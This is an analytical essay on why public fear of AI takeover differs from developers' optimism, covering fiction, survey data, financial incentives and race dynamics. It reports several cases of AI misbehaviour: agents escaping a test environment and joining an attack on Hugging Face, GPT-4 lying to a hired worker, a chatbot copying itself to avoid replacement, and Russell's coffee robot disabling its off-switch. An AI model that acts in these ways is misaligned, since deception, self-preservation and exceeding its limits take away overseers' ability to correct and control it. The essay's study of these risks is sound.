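# Public Fear, Developer Incentives and the Perceived Risk of Advanced AI

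## Who is being compared, and on what question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing, programming and planning. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build systems that would equal or surpass people at nearly all such work, and people disagree about whether those systems would endanger humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of US adults released on 30 September, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Experts tend to be more hopeful. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of US adults.

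The people who run the companies fit neither description. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger beside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI still run companies that build AI, but by September 2026 all three agreed that it was time to pace its development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

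Anyone who wants to explain this by films, or by money, has first to settle who disagrees with whom, and about what.

### What counts as a takeover

*Advanced AI* here means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including systems that developers expect but have not yet built. Researchers often use a stricter definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,778 published AI researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

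*Takeover* means an outcome in which AI systems, acting on their own, gain control that people cannot take back. This excludes a dictator using AI to run a police state, because the AI is not acting on its own. It also excludes much of what made the news in 2026, because the loss of control wasn't permanent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounted that in July, OpenAI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one) got out of a closed test environment, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI firm Hugging Face. That was alarming, but nobody lost control of the agents for good. By contrast, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that the safety researcher Paul Christiano had spoken of a "meaningful risk"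 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

The usual argument is that an AI could have reason to take over without hating anyone. Most goals are easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power. People already use those resources and may also try to switch the system off, so a capable enough system with almost any goal has reason to push them aside. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two versions of this argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that human bodies consist of useful resources. Altman wrote in a blog post that he thought the more likely danger was a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out in the course of doing something else.

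*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Every AI takeover that causes such a loss is an existential catastrophe, but AI could also contribute to one without taking over. For example, a terrorist might use a chatbot to design a virus that kills everyone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) allows that AI systems could cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors, describes a slower route in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and other parts of society until they have little say left, even if no single system plans it.

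Other harms are less closely tied to losing control of AI. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay distinguished AI itself seizing power from autocratic states using it for repression and individuals using it to make bioweapons, according to Semafor's summary. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent more about autonomous agents. Job loss and misinformation are also major concerns, though neither requires a loss of control. In the latest survey by AI Impacts, which has polled researchers since 2016, 83 percent said the spread of false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, and fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

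The word "catastrophic" is particularly easy to misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks. For 18 of those risks, the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nothing much changed. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. One very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the finding, though serious, has little to do with human extinction.

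### Four groups under one word

*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, published by International Business Times in September 2026, listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jacob Coxon together. Hinton and Bengio are academics who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yudkowsky co-founded a safety organisation. Coxon, 27, had just resigned from Anthropic. All four may be right, but they have different things to gain and lose.

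Company leaders and investors hold the largest *financial stakes*, which here means pay, shares, funding or career prospects that depend on how AI development goes. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported in March that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had put tens of millions of dollars into the US midterm elections, to elect candidates friendly to AI and to lobby for light regulation. Strict rules or public revulsion would cost these people a great deal. Warnings about AI might still benefit them, and Quartz read Amodei's essay as a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment. They also have a stake in avoiding extinction, but they share it with everyone else.

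Company staff usually have salaries and shares at risk, in smaller amounts. Some of them raise the matter unprompted. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in a series of video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the danger. SMARTmania cautions that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented among them. Coxon claimed in his resignation posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, that executives soften their language for the press and express fear in private. This is one man's account, and outsiders cannot check it. The big surveys do not help much either, because the researchers behind the AI Impacts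 survey think it probably under-represents people at the leading companies, who publish less and less at the conferences it samples from. So the opinions of ordinary engineers at these firms, who are nearest to the work, are among the least well measured.

Academic researchers' careers depend on grants, publications and reputation. Most would keep their jobs if commercial AI slowed down, although many take company funding, consult, or train students whom the companies then hire. Surveys of "AI researchers" mostly reach these academics, along with some industry authors. Researchers can also be skilled at building AI without knowing the arguments about losing control of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade those who study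 them, but it is just as possible that people who already worry seek them out, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Staff of safety organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety or Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't profit from sales of AI products. They depend mostly on donors who believe the danger is real. If the danger seemed remote, money and public attention would go elsewhere, so they have an incentive to present it as serious. This incentive doesn't prove that they are wrong about the risk, just as owning shares doesn't prove that AI developers' staff are wrong.

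People also move between these groups. Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, and Coxon left Anthropic over what he saw as recklessness. When worried people quit, those who remain are calmer on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. This *selection effect*, a difference between groups that comes from who joined or left, can look just like the effect of money on belief.

The remaining group is the *lay public*, people who do not work in AI and whom pollsters survey through national samples. Most have no direct financial stake in an AI company's success, though many have jobs that AI might take.

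### Concern, likelihood and probability

Suppose someone sets the 73 percent of Americans who are concerned beside the 5 percent chance that a typical AI researcher gave in 2023. The comparison looks dramatic and means nothing. The larger number is a share of people. The smaller is a probability, the median answer when Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". (The median rose to 10 percent in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, Portfolio reports.)

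Surveys on this subject measure one of three things. Some ask about concern, as Quinnipiac University did and YouGov did for *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Others ask for a rough likelihood in words. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 33 percent of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A Politico poll offered answers such as "almost certainly", "significant" and "moderate". Researchers more often give a numerical probability, which people in the field half-jokingly call p(doom).

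People's concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. They insure their homes against fires they do not expect to have. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Someone who believes the chance is 1 percent can consistently say she is very concerned, but she would probably not choose "high risk" in another poll. The gap between 73 percent and 33 percent can therefore be explained without anyone having changed their mind. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their own data, because they could not tell whether researchers who rated a scenario as concerning thought it disastrous, likely or both.

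The same person can also be both hopeful and worried. In that survey, 68 percent of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Pew's hopeful experts may well include many who share this worry, which a question about AI's effect on the country over twenty years would not reveal.

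Numerical estimates on this topic are less firm than they look, because they depend on the wording of the question, the time frame and who is asked. Grace and colleagues gave different random groups slightly different questions. When asked about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment by any route, 47 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. When asked only about human inability to control AI causing it, 51 percent did. The difference is small, but the second figure should not be higher, since one route cannot be likelier than all routes together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Wikipedia for a figure of 50 percent for Hinton with no deadline, while Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent within a decade was not unreasonable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between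 40 and 60 percent from an audience at Harvard University that was asked nearly the same question, but people who choose to attend an event about human extinction are not a representative sample.

### The takeover story and the first warnings

People feared intelligent machines before computers existed. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, a company sells artificial workers worldwide until they revolt and kill all but one human. Čapek called the workers robots, from *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour. The company keeps filling orders as the trouble grows, so the play already combines a machine revolt with suspicion of the people who sell the machines.

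Mathematicians took up the idea when computers arrived, and they borrowed from literature. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, warned that a machine might act too fast for people to interrupt it, so they should be sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. He illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him.

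I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, made an argument in 1965 that many later ones rest on. He wrote that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes his condition that the machine remain sufficiently controllable. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills all but one of the crew after it learns that they may disconnect it.

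*The Terminator* followed in 1984, with a military AI network that sends a humanoid killer back through time. Reynolds (2023) credits the series with shaping public ideas of AI for almost forty years and shows that it also reached officials, citing General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum". Safety organisations mostly find the film a nuisance. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about its work on AI risk had a Terminator in it, although real systems have no malevolence. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei likewise objected that some warnings of doom sounded like religion or science fiction, in an essay that also called the world "considerably closer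 to real danger" than in 2023.

Their complaint is partly fair, since the Terminator hunts an enemy and Wiener's broom only fetches water. But novelists, film-makers and mathematicians had been reading one another for decades, so a fear's resemblance to a film does not show which group it came from.

Today's disagreement has four competing explanations. The first is that people fear an AI takeover because films and news coverage have taught them to expect one. The second is that developers are hopeful because they stand to profit, which biases how they weigh the evidence. The third, from some critics, is that talk of catastrophe benefits the companies because it advertises the power of their products and may bring rules that only large firms can afford. The fourth is that the public and the developers trust different people and count different things as risks, so they could agree on many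 of the facts and still disagree about the danger.

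## The view that fear of takeover comes from films

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on. In July 2026 he told Axios that the idea of AI causing human extinction was "complete nonsense" and that policymakers shouldn't let science fiction drive AI policy (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*). On a podcast in January he had complained that respected people were spreading a "science fiction narrative", and remarked that many of us grew up enjoying such stories. He granted that the critics also say many sensible things but gave no examples, according to Landymore, in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*.

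Huang mostly asserts this view, while others argue for it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Facebook's chief AI scientist when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the reasoning in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen traces the fear of rebellious technology from the Prometheus myth through *Frankenstein* to the red-eyed robot that illustrates newspaper stories about AI.

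Proponents of this view argue that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, and that films have given nearly everyone a picture of machines rebelling. They consider that picture misleading because screenwriters create villains by giving machines human drives, such as ambition and the fear of death. Humans evolved those drives, they say, and engineers have no need to build them into a machine. On this view, people who work with real AI systems every day are less afraid because they know this and see how limited the systems are. They conclude that the public's fear comes from films and is very weak evidence about computers.

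### Why a film can feel like evidence

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked people whether letters such as K appear more often at the start of English words or in third place. Most people chose the start, because *kitchen* is easier to think of than *ask*, although all the letters in the test are more common in third place. People estimating the chance of an AI takeover have no past cases to count, so they may judge by how easily they can imagine one, which is easy for anyone who has seen *The Terminator*. A slow loss of human influence over the economy is harder to picture, and few films depict it.

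George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a slower mechanism. His *cultivation theory* holds that television repeats the same kinds of story for years, and that heavy viewers gradually come to think the real world works the same way. He found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own chance of meeting violence than light viewers did. The finding is disputed. In a 1979 Toronto study, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that the overall link between viewing and fear disappeared when they accounted for neighbourhood crime rates. People in dangerous areas watched more television and had more reason to be afraid. People have no experience of an AI takeover to compare with what they see in films, which makes cultivation plausible here, but only experiments and surveys can show whether it happens.

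Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic people in the field, wrote one of the best accounts of how fiction misleads people about AI. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) points out that nobody who had seen the Terminator films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the films give for a nuclear war. Viewers don't believe the films, but they treat them as a precedent, as if the war had happened on another planet and might happen again here. Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same when someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character did not exist.

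Yudkowsky also explains why correcting for the usual exaggerations of fiction is not enough. A novelist has to choose one future and fill it with detail, and can't write "I don't know". People then argue about whether that specific scenario will happen, though nobody has evidence for it, instead of asking which scenarios deserve attention. He quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that there are no films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, since that wouldn't be much fun to watch. A film about a robot war leads viewers to ask who would win, but Yudkowsky thinks a machine much cleverer than people would not give them the chance to fight one.

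So he accepts the psychology and still thinks the danger is real. These positions are consistent because, as he says of Vinge's novel, the issue has to be argued in its own right, whatever a novelist imagined. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of its origin the *genetic fallacy*. A man who fears sharks because he saw *Jaws* may still be swimming near one, but if *Jaws* is his only source, his fear gives nobody else a reason to leave the water. Similarly, if films were the only reason that 73 percent of Americans are concerned about human survival, the poll would be evidence of neither danger nor safety. Andreessen partly concedes this. He writes that a moral panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about, but argues that the fear is mistaken on its merits.

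### Whether a machine needs a motive

He argues that AI is "not alive", and so has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can. Pinker similarly writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". LeCun and Zador argue from biology that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They say people tend to assume that cleverness and ambition go together because our ancestors were violent social primates, and cleverness helped them rise in the group. Their counterexample is the orangutan, which is clever but lives mostly alone, and whose females do not seek dominance.

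This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to develop a lust for power, but the usual argument for takeover does not depend on that. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point in a public exchange with LeCun and Zador, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A nearby human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

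Let the coffee be worth a reward of 1, and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it gets there. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone, and 1 if it presses the button first. Pressing is better for any *p* above zero, so a robot that maximises its expected reward will press, even with no hatred or survival instinct.

LeCun replied that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine with such an objective and no safeguards. Cars could kill people if they had no brakes, but manufacturers fit brakes. In the sum, a safeguard is a penalty *c* that the designer adds for disabling a human. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot presses it only if *c* is smaller than *p*. Zador objected that humans would retaliate against a murderous coffee robot, which would also lower the value of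 pressing the button. LeCun added that people could build other machines to police the dangerous ones.

This works for one robot and one button, but Russell was worried about harms that nobody thinks to penalise in advance. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks years earlier, as evidence that people can change a bad objective once they notice the trouble. Russell took the same episode as evidence that clever engineers do put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. Both readings are fair. The two men differed on whether there would be time to correct a mistake made with a far more capable system. Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, and that Russell was not, given what was at stake. This is a disagreement about how much risk to accept, and neither side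 took its position from films.

In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints, Pinker also writes that a system that turned people into paperclips because it cared about nothing else would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would put it in charge. This is in tension with his other point, because if goals are separate from intelligence, a very intelligent machine need not care about people any more than it need seek power.

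Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes the most forceful recent case for this view by showing how people retell experiments as horror stories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a human to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, and lied to him about being a robot. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track. Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. Apollo Research, the safety firm that ran that test, had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered.

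These details greatly weaken the claim that the chatbots wanted to live, but they do less to weaken Russell's argument, which assumes that people supply the goal. Telling a system that nothing else matters amounts to setting *c* to zero, and the chatbot then behaved roughly as the coffee robot would, though with heavy prompting. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that real intelligence doesn't work this way, since a person who goes to fetch a coffee does not start hoarding the world's resources. But she also said that AI systems with access to bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". If so, what a machine has access to matters more than whether it really wants anything. The essay appeared in April, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack doesn't show a will to live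 either, but it shows that agents can get past limits their developers relied on.

### What closeness to the machines reveals

Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2017, LeCun said researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). People who build a technology know things about it that film audiences don't. When newspapers reported that same year that a Facebook chatbot had nearly turned evil, LeCun could say that such stories were a "complete misrepresentation" (The A.V. Club, *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*).

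That kind of knowledge is about how systems work now, so it is a weaker guide to what later systems will do, or to what happens when billions of people use them. Zador conceded much of this in the 2019 exchange, noting that better food production had contributed to an obesity epidemic and that the political effects of social media had surprised him. LeCun said in the same thread that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous systems of real intelligence, they were arguing about the sex of angels. That would be hard to say in 2026, when companies sell agents that work for hours on their own. Insiders also disagree with one another. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio won the same prize for the same line of research, but Hinton and Bengio are alarmed and LeCun is not.

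Huang's recent statements have a similar weakness. On Ezra Klein's podcast in September, he dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse as "not grounded on science", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*. Hinton would probably agree, since he had told CNN in August that such figures are a wild guess. But Huang had also told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and it is hard to see how evidence too thin to support 10 percent could support zero.

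He also compares AI to cars, which became safer as engineers improved them, and wants governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. Nvidia has since released software to keep agents within their authority, which the company claims could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, Hong reports. So Huang takes misbehaving agents seriously, as an engineering fault that people can fix. The comparison with cars holds as long as people survive the early failures and can learn from them, but a takeover is by definition a failure they could not reverse.

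### The same films in the laboratory

Some researchers also take hopeful pictures of AI from films. LeCun thinks most films get AI badly wrong, but he told a panel that *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, "didn't get it too wrong", according to AIPT. When OpenAI launched a talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, Sam Altman posted the word "her". Andreessen promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", a few pages before he insists that AI is only mathematics and code. Alan Jacobs calls this a bait and switch in his notes on the essay. The criticism is reasonable, because if a machine can be compassionate in the relevant sense without being alive, it is not clear why it couldn't be dangerous in the same sense.

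Some organisations encourage this on purpose. According to Scientific American, the Future of Life Institute runs competitions for stories in which AI turns out well, partly to give developers ideas about what to aim for. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show that fiction makes developers hopeful. But anyone who attributes the public's fear to films should at least consider whether fiction also explains developers' hopes.

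Fiction can also make people less afraid. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people picture robots that loathe humanity and so find the whole subject ridiculous. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, quotes her but disagrees about *The Terminator*. Skynet, the film's military network, attacks because people try to shut it down, not because it hates them. This is close to what Russell describes. In skluug's opinion, safety advocates disown the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound crazy.

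He would rather they used it, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on course for Earth, helped win political support for tracking real ones. Ord was not optimistic about repeating that success with other dangers. Asteroid researchers had an advantage that AI researchers lack, because astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter four years before the films came out.

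## The view that developers are hopeful because they profit

People who attribute the public's fear of AI to films take developers' calm for granted. Critics of the AI companies try to explain that calm. They think the danger would worry anyone who looked at it fairly, and that so many of the people closest to it sound hopeful because they profit from AI.

People who hold this view like to quote the novelist Upton Sinclair. While running for governor of California in 1934, he used to tell audiences that a man will struggle to understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". WIST (2020), a collection of quotations, traces the remark to his book about the campaign. Sinclair was joking about a man who really does fail to understand and so believes what he says, although people often use the line to call someone a liar.

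The sums at stake in AI are far larger than a salary. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Anthropic's public share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. According to Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Stuart Russell calls the potential gains from AI, an estimated $15 quadrillion, a "quadrillion dollar magnet". That is more than a hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. No company could collect all of it, but a small part would be enough to attract investors.

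Some people who have worked at the companies agree with the critics. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They added that the companies know a good deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do and how dangerous they are, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. If so, the public has to learn about the danger from people who could lose money by confirming it.

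The best-known critics, however, differ on what influences developers' views and statements about AI risk. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had acted very responsibly, as WHDH reported. He was describing tact towards an employer rather than a false belief. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), accused AI researchers of "various forms of denial", but suspected that the main cause of one prominent denial was tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI much cleverer than people would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, they accept that personal gain plays a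 part but think purely selfish calculation is overused as an explanation.

### Five routes from money to optimism

Money could lead to hopeful statements in several ways. Developers might deceive the public deliberately, engage in motivated reasoning, or feel committed to work they have already done. The firms might also end up with more hopeful people, and those with doubts might stay silent. Each of these would leave different evidence.

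If developers were knowingly playing down the danger, their private remarks and internal documents should be darker than their speeches, and they should change their story as soon as another became more profitable. Coxon's claim that executives confide fears they soften for the press would fit this. So would some of what Russell told the news agency AFP. He believes that every head of a leading AI company wants to "disarm", and NDTV quotes him as saying that some had told him so privately. But he also said that others had said so publicly, and several of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which people trying to hide a danger wouldn't usually do.

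*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Thomas Midgley, who poisoned himself with the same lead that he insisted was safe, whereas a liar would have avoided it. The same test can't be applied to AI, because nobody could avoid human extinction. If motivated reasoning affects people's views of AI risk, they should grow more hopeful after they acquire a financial stake, especially a large one. They should also stay hopeful in anonymous surveys, because they believe what they are saying. The effect should be greatest where the evidence is thin and leaves room for interpretation, as with the probability of extinction. Experiments that pay people to favour one conclusion can test whether the mechanism exists.

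In his essay, Russell reports hearing AI researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is no worry either. Clever people who accept that argument probably did not look hard for its flaws. Similarly, Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help people justify pushing ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that researchers now defend their work by saying China would otherwise get there first, although nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began. It may still be a good reason to continue, but it cannot be why they started.

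Developers may be hopeful as a group partly because worried people quit and partly because hopeful people are more likely to join. Yudkowsky and Soares, who spoke to many of the founders beforehand, say that people who fully understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that the people who did start them had found some way to convince themselves it would be fine. Investors add to the effect because they would rather fund a founder who expects to succeed. If selection explains developers' hope, new employees should be hopeful on their first day and stay about as hopeful however much they earn, while people who leave should be gloomier than those who stay. Selection could also make a company's staff more worried than the field as a whole. Anthropic's reputation for caution, for example, may attract people who think AI is dangerous.

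Commitment comes from effort as much as pay. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a problem does not want to hear that solving it would be a disaster, and her skills are worth less if the work stops. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they do it first, and argue about what to do with it after they have succeeded. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies his remark to AI. If commitment is the main cause, hope should depend on years of work rather than on shares. Veteran academics would be as hopeful as company veterans, and an engineer who sold all her shares would not become more worried. Hinton does not fit this explanation well, because he had worked on neural networks for about half a century when he warned about the dangers of AI.

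### Silence and the OpenAI exit agreements

Developers who keep quiet may not be hopeful. If the worried ones say nothing, the public hears mostly from their more optimistic colleagues and concludes that insiders are confident. In that case, staff would sound more pessimistic in anonymous surveys than under their own names, and criticism would increase once they had secured their shares or an employer had released them from a promise not to criticize it.

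The clearest evidence that a company used money in this way came out in May 2024. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (quoted in Willison, 2024) that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by staying long enough. For many people that was probably worth millions of dollars. According to Business Insider, an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

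Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him as head of OpenAI, and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published leaked documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. In April 2023, Altman had signed company papers that, according to Gizmodo, used equity as leverage over former staff. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the provision dated from 2019 but said his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Yet he had signed a termination letter telling leavers to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, as Hasnain quotes from the Vox article. The signatures show that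 both men had the chance to find out about the provision, but they do not prove that either knew, because executives sign many papers they haven't read closely.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, and that it released most of those employees from the ban on criticism. But in July whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from warning about risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) raised a similar concern in a letter to Altman in August.

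*A Right to Warn* appeared on 4 June, in the middle of this dispute. The signatories asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risk and using vested equity to punish it. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and protection for staff who go public after those channels fail. They accepted that companies could keep genuine trade secrets. They said ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them because those laws mainly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

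Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, the only current Google DeepMind employee on the list, gave his name. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI's staff feared reprisals.

Unvested shares can keep employees quiet even without an agreement to stay silent, because anyone who leaves early forfeits them. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any shares vest. Coxon gave his up by leaving after four months, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Axios noted that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. That timing is consistent with unvested shares keeping people quiet, but people who stay for years also see more that might worry them.

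### What competition adds

*Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell thinks company heads are stuck, because if one of them stopped alone, rivals would take the lead and investors would dismiss him. An example with invented numbers shows how a company head could be stuck in this way even if he badly wanted to avoid extinction.

Two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a very powerful AI. If both build it, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 20 percent. If only one does, the chance is 18 percent, because without a rival it can take slightly more care. If neither builds it, there is no risk. A's chief executive puts the value of survival, for herself and the people she cares about, at 100 points. If the world survives, building is worth another 10 points to her when both companies build, and 20 when only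 hers does. After a catastrophe she gets nothing. Her expected points are then:

| | B builds | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 0.80 × 110 = 88 | 0.82 × 120 = 98.4 |
| **A stops** | 0.82 × 100 = 82 | 100 |

If she expects B to build, she does better to build too, because building gives her 88 points and stopping gives her 82. If she could rely on B to stop, she would stop too, because stopping would give her 100 points and building 98.4. B's chief executive faces the same choice, so both would rather stop together than build together, but neither wants to stop first.

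Her calculation leaves out the harm to nearly everyone else. By stopping alone, she could remove two percentage points of risk, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths. As Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), most of the harm of extinction falls on other people. Someone who sincerely dislikes the prospect may therefore still take more risk than would be best for humanity, even without a rival.

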